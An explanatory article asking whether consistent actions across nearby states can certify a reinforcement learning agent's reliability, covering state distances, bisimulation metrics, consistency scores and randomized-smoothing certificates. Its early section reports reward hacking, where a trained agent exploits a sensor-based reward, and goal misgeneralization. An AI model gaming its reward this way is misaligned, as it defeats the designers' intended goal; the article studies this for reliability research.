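# Can behavioral consistency across nearby states certify that a reinforcement learning agent is reliable?

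## What it means for an agent to be consistent, correct and reliable

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behavior toward whatever has earned more. Suppose an agent trained this way steers a delivery robot through an office building. The robot is standing where two corridors meet, and the agent chooses "turn left". Before letting the robot move, an engineer tests the agent on 50 slightly altered versions of this situation (a few centimeters further along, a dimmer light, a battery one percent lower), and it chooses "turn left" in all of them.

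The engineer has learned that the agent's choice does not depend on the exact position of the robot or the brightness of the corridor. The test does not show whether left is the right way to go. The parcel may belong at the end of the other corridor, and an agent with a faulty picture of the building could turn left just as consistently. Still, most people would trust 50 out of 50 more than 26 out of 50, and they are not obviously wrong. We need a few terms to assess how far that trust is justified.

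### States, actions and values

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's position and heading, its battery charge and the parcel's destination. An *action* is one of the moves available to the agent. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and π(s) is the action it chooses in state s. Some policies choose at random among several actions, but for now we assume that the policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

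Rewards arrive over time, and an agent that looked only at the next one would plan badly. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore defines the *return* as the sum of all rewards from now on, each one shrunk a little more the later it comes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the robot earns a reward of 1 on delivery and nothing before, and γ is 0.99, a delivery 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and one 17 steps away is worth about 0.84.

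The *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. If turning left leads to a delivery in 15 steps and turning right takes two steps more, then Q(s, left) is 0.86 and Q(s, right) is 0.84. An agent that knew the Q-values for the best possible policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one. In practice, agents that use Q-values learn estimates of them from experience, and the estimates can be wrong. Many other agents adjust the policy directly without estimating Q-values. The definitions still apply to them, because the value of turning left depends on the building and the policy, whether or not the agent computes it.

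### The training reward and the intended goal

An agent's *training reward* is the number it learned to maximize, and its *intended goal* is what the designers want it to achieve. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, states, "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent". That is a fair description of training, but the designers had a goal first and wrote the reward signal to stand in for it. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the two differ because people's real preferences over outcomes are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent gets an approximation.

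An agent can earn a high reward without doing what people want it to do. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a small simulated world in which the reward comes from a sensor, but the real aim is to get the cleaning done. A standard deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action, was trained on the sensor reading alone. It found two separate ways to exploit the difference between the reading and the real aim, which is known as reward hacking. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in industry, where a client buys a finished policy from a vendor. The vendor may have trained the policy on a reward that leaves out some of the client's requirements, and the client cannot look inside the policy to find out.

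Even a reward that fits the training situations perfectly can leave the goal open elsewhere. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a work surface that never held anything but mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on it. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three. (An agent that competently pursues a goal which matched the intended one only during training exhibits goal misgeneralization.)

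For these reasons it is the intended goal that has to settle what counts as correct. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of an action measured by the intended goal, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. Action a is *correct* in state s if

Q*(s, a) ≥ (the highest Q* of any action in s) − ε,

where ε is a stated tolerance. With ε at 0.01, only turning left is correct at the robot's junction. With ε at 0.05, either turn will do, and for an office parcel that is probably the more sensible standard.

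Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that an agent can fall short of the best possible performance and still do good. They draw the line between beneficial and detrimental at the value people would have had if nobody had deployed the agent. This gives a rough upper limit for the tolerance ε. Wherever the best action does better than having no robot at all, ε should be small enough that every "correct" action does too.

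An agent can choose the wrong action because it misjudges how much training reward an action will bring. Better estimates fix that problem, but even an agent with perfect estimates can choose wrongly if it was trained on the wrong reward.

### Reliability and local consistency

Correctness applies to a single decision, whereas an agent is *reliable* if it fails with at most a stated probability over a stated range of situations. For example, we might claim that an agent fails at most one delivery in a thousand in a particular building during office hours. Nobody could check this claim if it didn't specify the building and the hours.

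Someone must also decide what counts as a failure. GS and colleagues count an episode (one complete run of the task) as failed if the agent misses the client's objective or exceeds a safety budget. They use both conditions because an agent judged on safety alone could have a perfect record by ending every episode immediately.

"Consistency" has several meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the word for repeatability, meaning whether an agent does the same thing when it runs several times under identical conditions. They treat this as one component of reliability, so their notion of reliability is broader than a failure rate. Their score for consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 0 on a task if it succeeds half the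 time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares policies from separate training runs, and it includes a warning that a policy which never varies its action would meet the consistency requirement trivially.

The engineer's 50 queries measure *local consistency*, the degree to which a policy chooses the same action throughout a *neighborhood*. A neighborhood is the set of states that count as close to a given state under a chosen distance or sampling rule. The engineer can compute local consistency without knowing the intended goal, which here is where the parcel should go.

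### Four combinations

Consistency and correctness are defined separately, so a decision can be only consistent, only correct, both or neither. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) happen to give an example of each in *STACHE*. They studied agents at three stages of training on Taxi, a standard practice problem in which a taxi on a small grid has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. They worked outward from a chosen state in small changes, such as moving the taxi one cell or the passenger to another stop, and counted the connected states in which the agent's action stayed the same.

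| | Action holds across nearby states | Action soon changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Fully trained agent drives south toward the passenger (125 states) | Fully trained agent picks up the passenger at its own location (3 states) |
| **Incorrect** | Untrained agent drives north into a wall (9 states) | Half-trained agent drives north, away from the passenger (1 state) |

The wall is the weakest of these examples because it involves only nine of the problem's 500 states, and whether that counts as consistency depends on how large a region the definition requires. A hypothetical delivery robot that turns left at every junction is a clearer example. It is perfectly consistent in every neighborhood of states, but wrong wherever the parcel is to the right.

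The pickup's region is narrow because of a real boundary in the task, but a naive consistency test would flag it. The region's three states differ only in the passenger's destination, which doesn't affect whether to let the passenger in. One cell away, a pickup is no longer possible, so the trained agent correctly switches to driving. A delivery robot at a junction faces a similar boundary, since turning left a meter further on may send it into a wall.

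### Certificates and predictors

A *certificate* is a guarantee with stated assumptions and a stated probability of error. To certify a policy's reliability, GS and colleagues run it for N episodes under a stated level of sensor and motor noise and count the failures. From the count they calculate an upper bound on the true failure probability, at a chosen confidence level. The guarantee assumes that the episodes are independent and come from the same distribution. They certify the policy only if the bound falls below a threshold the client has set in advance, such as 5 percent.

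*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The bound is 13.9 percent after 20 such trials and 5.8 percent after 50, so the robot would need 59 flawless deliveries to be certified at the 5 percent threshold.

The same formula applies to the engineer's 50 queries. If the engineer drew the 50 altered states independently and at random from the neighborhood, then 50 matching answers certify, with 95 percent confidence, that the policy chooses something other than "turn left" in at most 5.8 percent of the neighborhood. This result can be confused with the one for 50 successful deliveries because both give a bound of 5.8 percent, but the deliveries were checked for whether parcels arrived, and the queries only for whether answers matched.

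A *predictor* is weaker than a certificate. It is a quantity correlated with the outcome of interest, so knowing it improves one's guess. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a predictor for agents that run on large language models. They ran each task ten times, found the points where different runs had reached the same situation, and scored how often the runs then took the same action. They measured how well this score separated successes from failures using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful task scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their score's AUROC averaged 0.811, but on one benchmark, a simulated shopping site, some tasks that failed in every run scored as highly consistent. The result gives a fair idea of how a useful predictor behaves, but it is weak evidence about a robot's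 neighboring states because the study compared repeated runs of language-model agents.

A score can predict whether an answer is right even if it can't be read as a probability. Plaut imagines a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. As a probability, 0.8 is badly misleading, since every answer with that score is wrong, but the score still separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Using it requires knowing that the threshold lies between 0.8 and 0.9, which takes past cases with known outcomes.

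If its assumptions hold, a certificate is wrong no more often than its stated error probability. But a predictor's past accuracy doesn't limit how often it will be wrong in a new building.

### Why people want a consistency test

A consistency score is useful mainly when failures are hard to count, as they often are. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of at most one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and someone has to judge the outcome of each one. Measuring consistency requires no such judgments, because it compares the agent's answers only with each other. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), a study of language models on financial questions, a growing number of evaluation methods use consistency as a proxy for correctness, but few people have checked how well the proxy works among answers that are wrong.

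A consistency test also needs no access to the agent's internals. GS and colleagues note that vendors often deliver a policy as a sealed program or a remote service to protect their intellectual property. The client can only send in a state and get back an action. Elashkin and Grumberg computed all their regions from such queries.

Testing an agent by letting it act can also be dangerous. Plaut gives a minimal example called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no further information can find out which is which only by taking one of them, and by then it is too late to use the knowledge. Trial and error works when mistakes can be repaired. We can compute what a policy would do at the top of a staircase without moving the robot. A simulator also avoids the risk, but its results depend on how well it matches the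 real staircase.

### Prediction or guarantee

"Does consistency show that the action is correct?" is really two questions, and different evidence bears on each.

Whether consistency predicts correctness is an empirical question. One could compare the share of correct actions at junctions where the robot's agent gave 50 matching answers out of 50 with the share at junctions where its answers were split. The result may vary between agents and between easy and hard situations. Even a modest correlation could be useful, for example in deciding which of the robot's choices a human should check first.

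Matching answers alone cannot guarantee correctness, however many favorable cases there are, because the robot that always turns left is consistent even when left is wrong. A guarantee would need further assumptions about how the correct action varies from one state to the next, how the agent makes its mistakes, or how closely the training reward tracks the intended goal. We still need to determine which assumptions would be sufficient, and whether an engineer at the junction could ever have grounds to believe them.

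## Which states count as nearby, and how consistency is measured

A consistency score depends on which states the tester counts as neighbors, so the tester has to choose them before measuring consistency. The engineer in the office building tried a few centimeters of displacement, a dimmer light and a slightly emptier battery. If the engineer had also changed the address on the parcel, some of the 50 answers should have changed too, and 50 matching answers would have indicated a problem.

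This example uses a grid of four columns and three rows, small enough to work by hand. The robot moves one cell at a time, and its parcel is addressed to either the west office, at the left end of the middle row, or the east office, at the right end. A state consists of the robot's column and row and the parcel's address, which gives 22 states, leaving out the two in which the robot is already at the addressed office. A delivery earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, so a delivery n moves away is worth 0.9ⁿ. Each cell below shows the agent's move with a west parcel before the slash and its move with an east parcel after it.

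| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | ↓ / ↓ | ↓ / ↓ | ↓ / ↓ | ↓ / ↓ |
| **Middle row** | west office / → | ← / → | **← / →** | ← / east office |
| **Bottom row** | ↑ / → | ← / → | ← / → | ← / ↑ |

Every move this agent makes lies on a shortest route, so it is always correct. We will test it in column 3 of the middle row with a west parcel, where it moves left.

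### Distances between observations and between named variables

An agent that steers by camera receives thousands of numbers at each step. The simplest way to measure the distance between two images is to subtract one from the other, pixel by pixel, and combine the differences. Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010) point out in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making* that the neighborhood is a ball if the distance is the square root of the summed squares, and a box if it is the largest single difference.

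Neither version requires any knowledge of the task, which makes both easy to use but unreliable. Dimming the corridor changes every pixel but not the right move, whereas a different address label changes only a few pixels and may reverse the right move. In *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) built a simulated task of this kind, in which the agent has to jump over a red obstacle but strike a green one.

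Elashkin and Grumberg measure distance over named variables instead. They add up the differences in the numerical variables and then add 1 for every category that doesn't match:

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over numerical variables + the number of categorical variables that differ

On our grid, a robot one cell to the left is at distance 1. A robot in the same cell with a parcel for the other office is also at distance 1, but its best move is in the opposite direction.

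The user picks the variables, and Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that a different choice can change the distance between two states. Units also affect the distance. If the robot's log gave positions in centimeters and the cells were 50 centimeters wide, moving one cell would count 50 times as much as readdressing the parcel. In MiniGrid, a simple navigation task, Elashkin and Grumberg treat the agent's heading as a category, so a half turn counts the same as a quarter turn. Their distance also doesn't account for whether the agent can ever reach the neighboring state. Only 404 of the 500 states in the Taxi problem are reachable, and a neighborhood may include some of the other 96.

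### Neighbors made by altering the observation

Data augmentation means making altered copies of an observation, for example by cropping, shifting or recoloring an image. Developers mostly use it to add variety to limited training data, but it can also generate neighbors for a test. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) do this for classifiers, programs that assign labels to images or texts, in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*. They would like to test all realistic inputs within some radius of the original. Since nobody can list all of these inputs, they sample altered copies and control the size of the neighborhood by how strongly they alter the original.

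For the test to be fair, the alteration must not change what the agent ought to do. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) gives a formal condition. A transformation f is *optimality-invariant* if

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every state s, action a and setting ν,

where ν might be the number of pixels by which f shifts the image. Each action must be worth exactly as much after the alteration as before.

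Whether an alteration meets this condition depends on the task. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), random cropping meets it in most robot-control simulations, because the robot stands in the middle of the picture and cropping removes only background. Rotating or flipping the picture can produce errors unless someone adjusts the actions to match. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent rewarded for moving right, where the same reward may no longer be correct after the image is rotated. Mirroring the image of our robot's junction would make a correct left turn wrong.

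The survey and *Don't Touch What Matters* (2022) also require the policy to act the same on the original and the altered copy. This is a reasonable goal for training, but it would make a consistency test circular, because an alteration would count as harmless only if the agent had already passed the test on it.

The agent's own value estimates can't show whether altering an image changed the task. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) examined fully trained agents whose training images had only been shifted slightly. Stronger alterations, such as overlaying another picture, caused large differences in their estimated Q-values. Such a difference could mean that the alteration changed the task or that the agent misjudged an unfamiliar image, and someone who knows the right action has to determine which.

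Optimality-invariant alterations are the safest to use, but they are also rather mild. The survey finds that they add too little variety to help an agent generalize. A test restricted to them has a similar weakness, because an agent can pass it easily and still go wrong when something important changes.

### Behavioral distances

We could instead call two states close if acting in them has similar consequences. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, object that this is too strict. The probabilities usually come from experiments, and a tiny error in one of them makes two equivalent states count as different. They therefore replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance. In the form that Le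 Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, use, it reads

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

- R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, so the first term is the gap in immediate reward.
- P(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state.
- W, the Wasserstein or Kantorovich distance, is the lowest cost of turning one set of probabilities into the other. Ferns and colleagues describe it as a shipping problem, in which moving a unit of probability from one state to another costs the distance d between those states.
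- γ discounts differences that lie in the future.
- The maximum means that two states are only as close as the action that separates them most.

Suppose two corridors each end in a door. One door opens 90 percent of the time and the other 91 percent, and the parcel is lost if the door stays closed. An open door (reward 1) and a closed one (reward 0) are at distance 1. Turning one set of probabilities into the other means moving 0.01 of probability over that distance, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the two corridors are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 apart. Under exact bisimilarity, even this small difference means the corridors are not equivalent.

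Because d appears on both sides of the formula, computing it takes repeated passes. One starts with all distances at zero, applies the formula to every pair of states, and repeats this with the new distances. Ferns and colleagues prove, for a version with scaled rewards, that the error after n passes is at most cⁿ, where c is the weight on the future. With c at 0.9, the error falls below 0.01 after 44 passes. Each pass requires the full table of rewards and probabilities, and involves solving a shipping problem for each action and each pair of states.

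The best achievable values of two states differ by at most d(s, s′), a result that *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates. Le Lan and colleagues prove the same bound for the value of each action. Moving from s to s′ can therefore lower the best action's value by at most d(s, s′) and raise another action's value by at most d(s, s′). If the best action's value in s exceeds every other action's by more than 2d(s, s′), that action is also the best in s′.

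In practice, however, the formula uses the training reward. If this reward doesn't depend on vases and a vase doesn't get in the robot's way, the distance between a work surface with a vase and one without is zero. The bound then holds for the training reward but may be false for the intended goal.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) calls the maximum over actions pessimistic, since it includes actions with low rewards, and notes that it is intractable when actions vary continuously. Many researchers therefore use a policy-dependent version, which compares only the rewards and next states under one given policy. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the usual form of this version cannot capture certain scenarios. Agarwal and colleagues find such distances too strict in some cases and too permissive in others.

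Our grid has cases of both kinds. The table below gives the distance from our test state to three other states in the middle row. It includes two further distances. One, from Le Lan and colleagues, is the largest gap in Q* for any action. The other is the *policy similarity metric* of Agarwal and colleagues, which replaces the reward gap in the policy-dependent formula with the difference between the best actions themselves. (For this row, "wait" counts as the best action once the robot has arrived.)

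| Distance from column 3, west parcel | Column 2, west parcel (best move: left) | Column 3, east parcel (best move: right) | Column 2, east parcel (best move: right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named variables | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bisimulation | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Policy-dependent bisimulation | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Largest gap in Q* | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Policy similarity | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

"Left" is still the best move only in column 2 with a west parcel, yet bisimulation puts that state furthest away. If both robots go left twice, one delivers after one move, for 0.9, and the other after two, for 0.81. Because these rewards arrive at different steps, the gaps add up to 1.71, although the best achievable values differ by just 0.09. Policy-dependent bisimulation gives a distance of zero between two states with opposite best moves, because both robots deliver after exactly two moves. Agarwal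 and colleagues observed the same thing in a simulated jumping task, where states at distance zero required different actions.

### The neighborhood dilemma

The last two rows of the table order the states sensibly, but filling them in required the best route from every cell. Anyone who has those routes can look up the correct move without testing for consistency. Agarwal and colleagues concede that, for this reason, copying actions between states using their exact metric is impractical. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, compares five ways of treating states as equivalent, from "same rewards and next states" to "same best action". The stricter kinds can be worked out from a model of the environment, but grouping states by their optimal values requires solving the task first.

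If the distance measure ignores the task, states it counts as nearby may require different actions. A tester who finds inconsistent behavior across those states can't tell whether the agent is behaving erratically or changing its action where it should, and consistent behavior may mean that the agent failed to make a necessary change.

How consistent a policy appears depends heavily on how the distance between states is defined, as two extreme cases described by Le Lan and colleagues show. The identity metric puts every state at distance 1 from every other, so within any smaller radius a state has no neighbors and every policy is perfectly consistent. The trivial metric sets all distances to zero, so only a policy that takes the same action in every state is consistent. The useful distances lie between these extremes, and Le Lan and colleagues rank them by how finely they separate states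 and by which value functions are guaranteed to vary smoothly under them.

Bisimulation guarantees that Q* varies smoothly. Lax bisimulation, a relaxed form, may match an action in one state with a different action in the other, and it guarantees smoothness only for the value of the best action. On our grid, it would treat a west parcel in column 3 and an east parcel in column 2 as identical because they are mirror images.

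Le Lan and colleagues generated 100 random decision problems with 200 states and 5 actions each. They assumed that Q* was known in some of the states and copied it to every other state from its nearest known neighbor. The distance built from Q* did particularly well, ordinary bisimulation did worse, and lax bisimulation failed to generalize. But the distance that did best can only be computed if Q* is already known in every state.

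They also prove a lemma that limits what any consistency test can require. If the state space is connected, the actions are discrete, and a deterministic policy is continuous (it never jumps from one action to another), then the policy takes the same action everywhere. So if a robot's position varies continuously and it sometimes turns left and sometimes right, there must be points where an arbitrarily small displacement changes its choice. A good agent therefore has to be inconsistent somewhere, and its reliability depends on switching actions in the right places.

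One can partly avoid this problem by computing a task-based distance where the task is already solved and training a network to extend it to new states. Agarwal and colleagues did this for the jumping task, training on 18 of its 286 variants, which differ in obstacle position and floor height. When the training variants were spread widely over the range, their agents solved 87 percent of the rest, compared with 51 percent for augmentation alone and 41 percent for augmentation plus a bisimulation distance. The method worked almost as well when they computed the distance from policies that chose the wrong action up to 40 percent of the time, so the solutions used to compute the distance need not be perfect.

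But when the training variants were bunched together, success fell to 52 percent, and the agents succeeded only close to variants they had trained on. These experiments tested how well agents generalize rather than whether a consistency test works, but they suggest that a learned distance is most trustworthy near situations where someone already knows the right action.

In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez learn a simplified model of an unknown environment. They bound the policy-dependent bisimulation distance between states that the model merges, using reward and transition errors that they can estimate from data. The bound is looser for states the agent rarely visits, which are the states where one would most want the test.

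### Five scores

Once we have chosen a neighborhood, we can measure consistency in several ways. Our test state has five neighbors at distance 1 under the named-variable distance. The agent chooses left in three of them (the cells to the left, to the right and below), down in the cell above, and right in the same cell with an east parcel.

The **majority share** is the fraction of neighbors that receive the most common action, here 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. Ng and colleagues estimate it for classifiers from 10 altered copies of each input and average it over a dataset. Ten samples give only a rough estimate for a single decision. If the true share is 80 percent, the estimate will be 60 percent or less about one time in eight.

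The most common action among the neighbors may also differ from the one the agent is about to take. If 45 of 50 altered states yield "turn right" while the robot is turning left, the majority share is 90 percent, but that majority disagrees with the robot's choice, which could still be correct. In the jumping task, each training run contains several moves to the right and exactly one jump, so a vote among states along the run could easily go against the jump when it is needed. A tester who wants to know about the chosen action should count how many neighbors agree with it.

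**Entropy.** Entropy measures how scattered the neighbors' actions are. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each action. It is 0 if all neighbors take the same action and 2 bits if four actions are equally common. For our shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it is 1.37 bits. Unlike the majority share, it depends on whether the neighbors in the minority all take the same action or several different ones. Ng and colleagues found that it did about as well as the majority share or slightly worse.

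The **connected region**, which Elashkin and Grumberg call the *robustness region*, is the set of connected states in which the agent chooses the same action. They counted these states in the Taxi problem. The region has no fixed radius, and it excludes a state with the same action if every path to that state crosses one with a different action.

The **distance to the nearest flip** is the size of the smallest change to the state that makes the agent choose differently. Here it is 1, achieved by either moving up one cell or readdressing the parcel.

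The **margin** is the gap in estimated value between the best action and the runner-up, and measuring it doesn't require any neighboring states. From our test state, going left leads to a delivery in two moves, worth 0.81, and any other move leads to a delivery in four, worth 0.656, so the margin is 0.154. Rachelson and Lagoudakis call this gap the domination value and use it to calculate how far from a state the best action is certain to remain best, provided that values change no faster than a known rate.

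To find the region, Elashkin and Grumberg use a breadth-first search, which works outward from the test state in layers:

1. Put the test state in a queue and mark it as seen.
2. Take the state at the front of the queue and query the policy there.
3. If the action is the same as in the test state, add this state to the region. Put all its unseen neighbors at distance 1 at the back of the queue and mark them as seen.
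4. If the action differs, record the state as part of the boundary and don't search beyond it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

On our grid, the cells to the left, right and below join the region in the first layer, while the cell above and the east parcel go on the boundary. From the three new members, the search reaches columns 2 and 4 of the bottom row, where the agent also goes left. The agent takes a different action in all further neighbors. The region therefore has 6 states, the boundary has 9, and the search has queried 15 of the 22 states.

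The search also finds the nearest flip, because a shortest path to it passes only through states with the original action. Otherwise, one of those states would be a nearer flip. For large problems, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops after checking every state as far away as the first flip. In our case, that takes 6 queries.

We can now compare this agent with the robot that always goes left:

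| Score | Agent that is always correct | Robot that always goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share | 60% | 100% |
| Entropy | 1.37 bits | 0 bits |
| Connected region | 6 of 22 states | 22 of 22 states |
| Nearest flip | distance 1 | none |

The always-left robot gets the same perfect scores when it stands in that cell with an east parcel, even though going left is worth 0.73 and going right is worth 0.90. The table omits the margin because it depends on value estimates, which this robot may not have. The mistake would show in a margin calculated from the true values, but an agent that wrongly estimated left at 0.9 and right at 0.7 would have a margin of 0.2 in favor of the wrong move.

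The scores can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the engineer adds a variable for whether the corridor light is on, which the correct agent ignores. The region doubles to 12 states and the majority share rises from 60 to 67 percent. Two agents' scores are comparable only if they are calculated with the same variables, units and radius.

### Other things called consistency

All these scores compare one policy's choices in different states. Other researchers keep the state fixed and vary something else.

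Rabanser and colleagues compare repeated runs of one agent from the same state. This comparison is trivial when the policy and environment are both deterministic, because every run is then the same. Agents built on large language models vary between runs, and *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) adapts bisimulation to measure how much. It scores each pair of actions from two independent runs as 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the case is unclear. The measure, U, is the expected sum of these scores, discounted by γ per step. With γ at 0.9, U lies between 0 and 10.

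The chance that two runs accumulate a disagreement of δ or more is at most U/δ. If U is 0.1, at most 10 percent of pairs of runs reach a total disagreement of 1 or more, where 1 is the amount produced by an outright contradiction at the first step. Abichandani and colleagues contrast this measure with pass^k, the probability that k runs in a row all succeed, which requires someone to judge the outcomes.

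*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures consistency between training runs. It averages the difference between the action probabilities of two separately trained policies over the states that such policies tend to visit. This is a measure of the training method's consistency. Two runs can agree closely in every state even if both policies switch from left to right at the slightest displacement, as long as they switch in the same places.

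*Ensembles* are sets of models trained for the same task, whose disagreement is used as a sign of uncertainty. The same study trains two networks side by side to estimate Q-values and uses the gap between their estimates as a stand-in for the gap between separate training runs. This takes far less computation than training the whole agent again. But both networks learn from the same data and the same reward, so an error in the data or the reward can skew both estimates in the same way, leaving no gap between them.

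## What a stability certificate proves

The engineer's 50 altered observations may all produce "turn left" while an untested one, almost identical to them, produces "turn right". A *stability certificate* rules this out, because it is a proof that the chosen action stays the same for every observation within a stated distance of the original. Testing alone can't provide such a proof, since there are infinitely many observations to test and a neural network's output can change sharply between two that look the same. Researchers therefore often smooth the network's output first and then prove something about the smoothed version.

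### The certified radius

This technique, called randomized smoothing, comes from classification. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarizes the original version: add random noise to an input many times, and return the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label is sufficiently more frequent than the others, no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, adapted the idea to agents that choose actions by their Q-values. Their method works as follows:

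1. Make many copies of the current observation, and add Gaussian (normally distributed) noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Estimate the Q-values for every copy, and average them for each action.
3. Take the action with the highest average, and note the runner-up.
4. Calculate the *certified radius* r from these two averages:

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best action and the runner-up, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, because half of a normal distribution lies below its mean, and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

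Suppose the averages at the robot's junction are 0.8 for turning left and 0.6 for turning right, and σ is 0.1. The radius is then 0.05 × (0.842 − 0.253), or about 0.029. If the observation changes by no more than that, the agent still turns left.

The proof relies on averaging over noisy copies of the observation. A small shift in the observation barely changes the distribution of these copies, so the averages barely change either. Wu and colleagues show that σ · Φ⁻¹(q) never changes by more than the distance the observation moves. In the example, this quantity is 0.084 for left and 0.025 for right. A shift of size d can lower the first by at most d and raise the second by at most d, so left keeps the higher value as long as d is less than half the 0.059 gap between them. The argument requires the Q-values to lie within a known range, which Wu and colleagues ensure by clipping them, but it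 doesn't require them to be accurate.

Adding more noise makes the averages steadier, but it also blurs the difference between the best action and the runner-up. If σ doubled to 0.2 and the averages stayed at 0.8 and 0.6, the radius would double to 0.059. If the extra noise pulled the average for left down to 0.7, the radius would be 0.027, slightly less than before. The best amount of noise depends on the task. Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods, and in the Atari game Freeway some of their agents tolerated a σ of 1.0. In Pong, only values between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the methods.

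In practice, the averages come from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate can be wrong. Wu and colleagues subtract an allowance for sampling error from the best action's average and add it to the runner-up's. At 95 percent confidence for each bound, averages of 0.8 and 0.6 need about 150 copies to yield any certificate, and 10,000 copies certify a radius of only 0.026. When certification fails, their agent still takes the top action, whereas the original method for classifiers abstains.

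A radius of 0.029 is also small for a camera image, because the distance is the square root of the summed squares and small changes to many pixels add up. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, dimming every pixel by 0.01 moves the observation by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which is about 34 times the certified radius. The engineer's dimmer corridor would fall far outside the certificate, although dimming the light doesn't change the task.

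### A certified action can be wrong

Wu and colleagues define the certification of an action as the largest radius ε for which π(s + δ) = π(s) for every change δ of size ε or less. This equation compares the agent's choices with each other, not with the correct action. If the network swaps the values, giving 0.8 to the wrong turn and 0.6 to the correct one, the radius is still 0.029. A more confident mistake gets a larger radius, such as 0.108 when the averages are 0.95 for the wrong turn and 0.3 for the correct one.

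The certificate is still useful if the agent's original choice was correct. Wu and colleagues assume that a disturbance changes only what the agent observes, not the robot, the building or the parcel. The correct action therefore stays the same, so an agent that chooses correctly from a clean image also chooses correctly from every image within the radius. But someone has to establish by other means that the original choice was correct.

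A large radius can guarantee an error when real situations look alike but require different actions. Suppose a west parcel and an east parcel require opposite turns, and their images lie within the radius of each other. The certificate then proves that the agent turns the same way for both, so one of those turns must be wrong.

The proof also covers only the smoothed policy, which averages over noisy copies of its input before it acts. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) compared certified radii with actual success in a simulation where four robots, all using the same policy, try to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid. Success is the share of robots that arrive in time. The table shows results for the most damaging of 21 attacks on the robots' observations.

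| Training | Success without attack | Success under worst attack | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| With attacks | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| With attacks, then further practice with a stability term | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| With attacks, then imitation with a stability term | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

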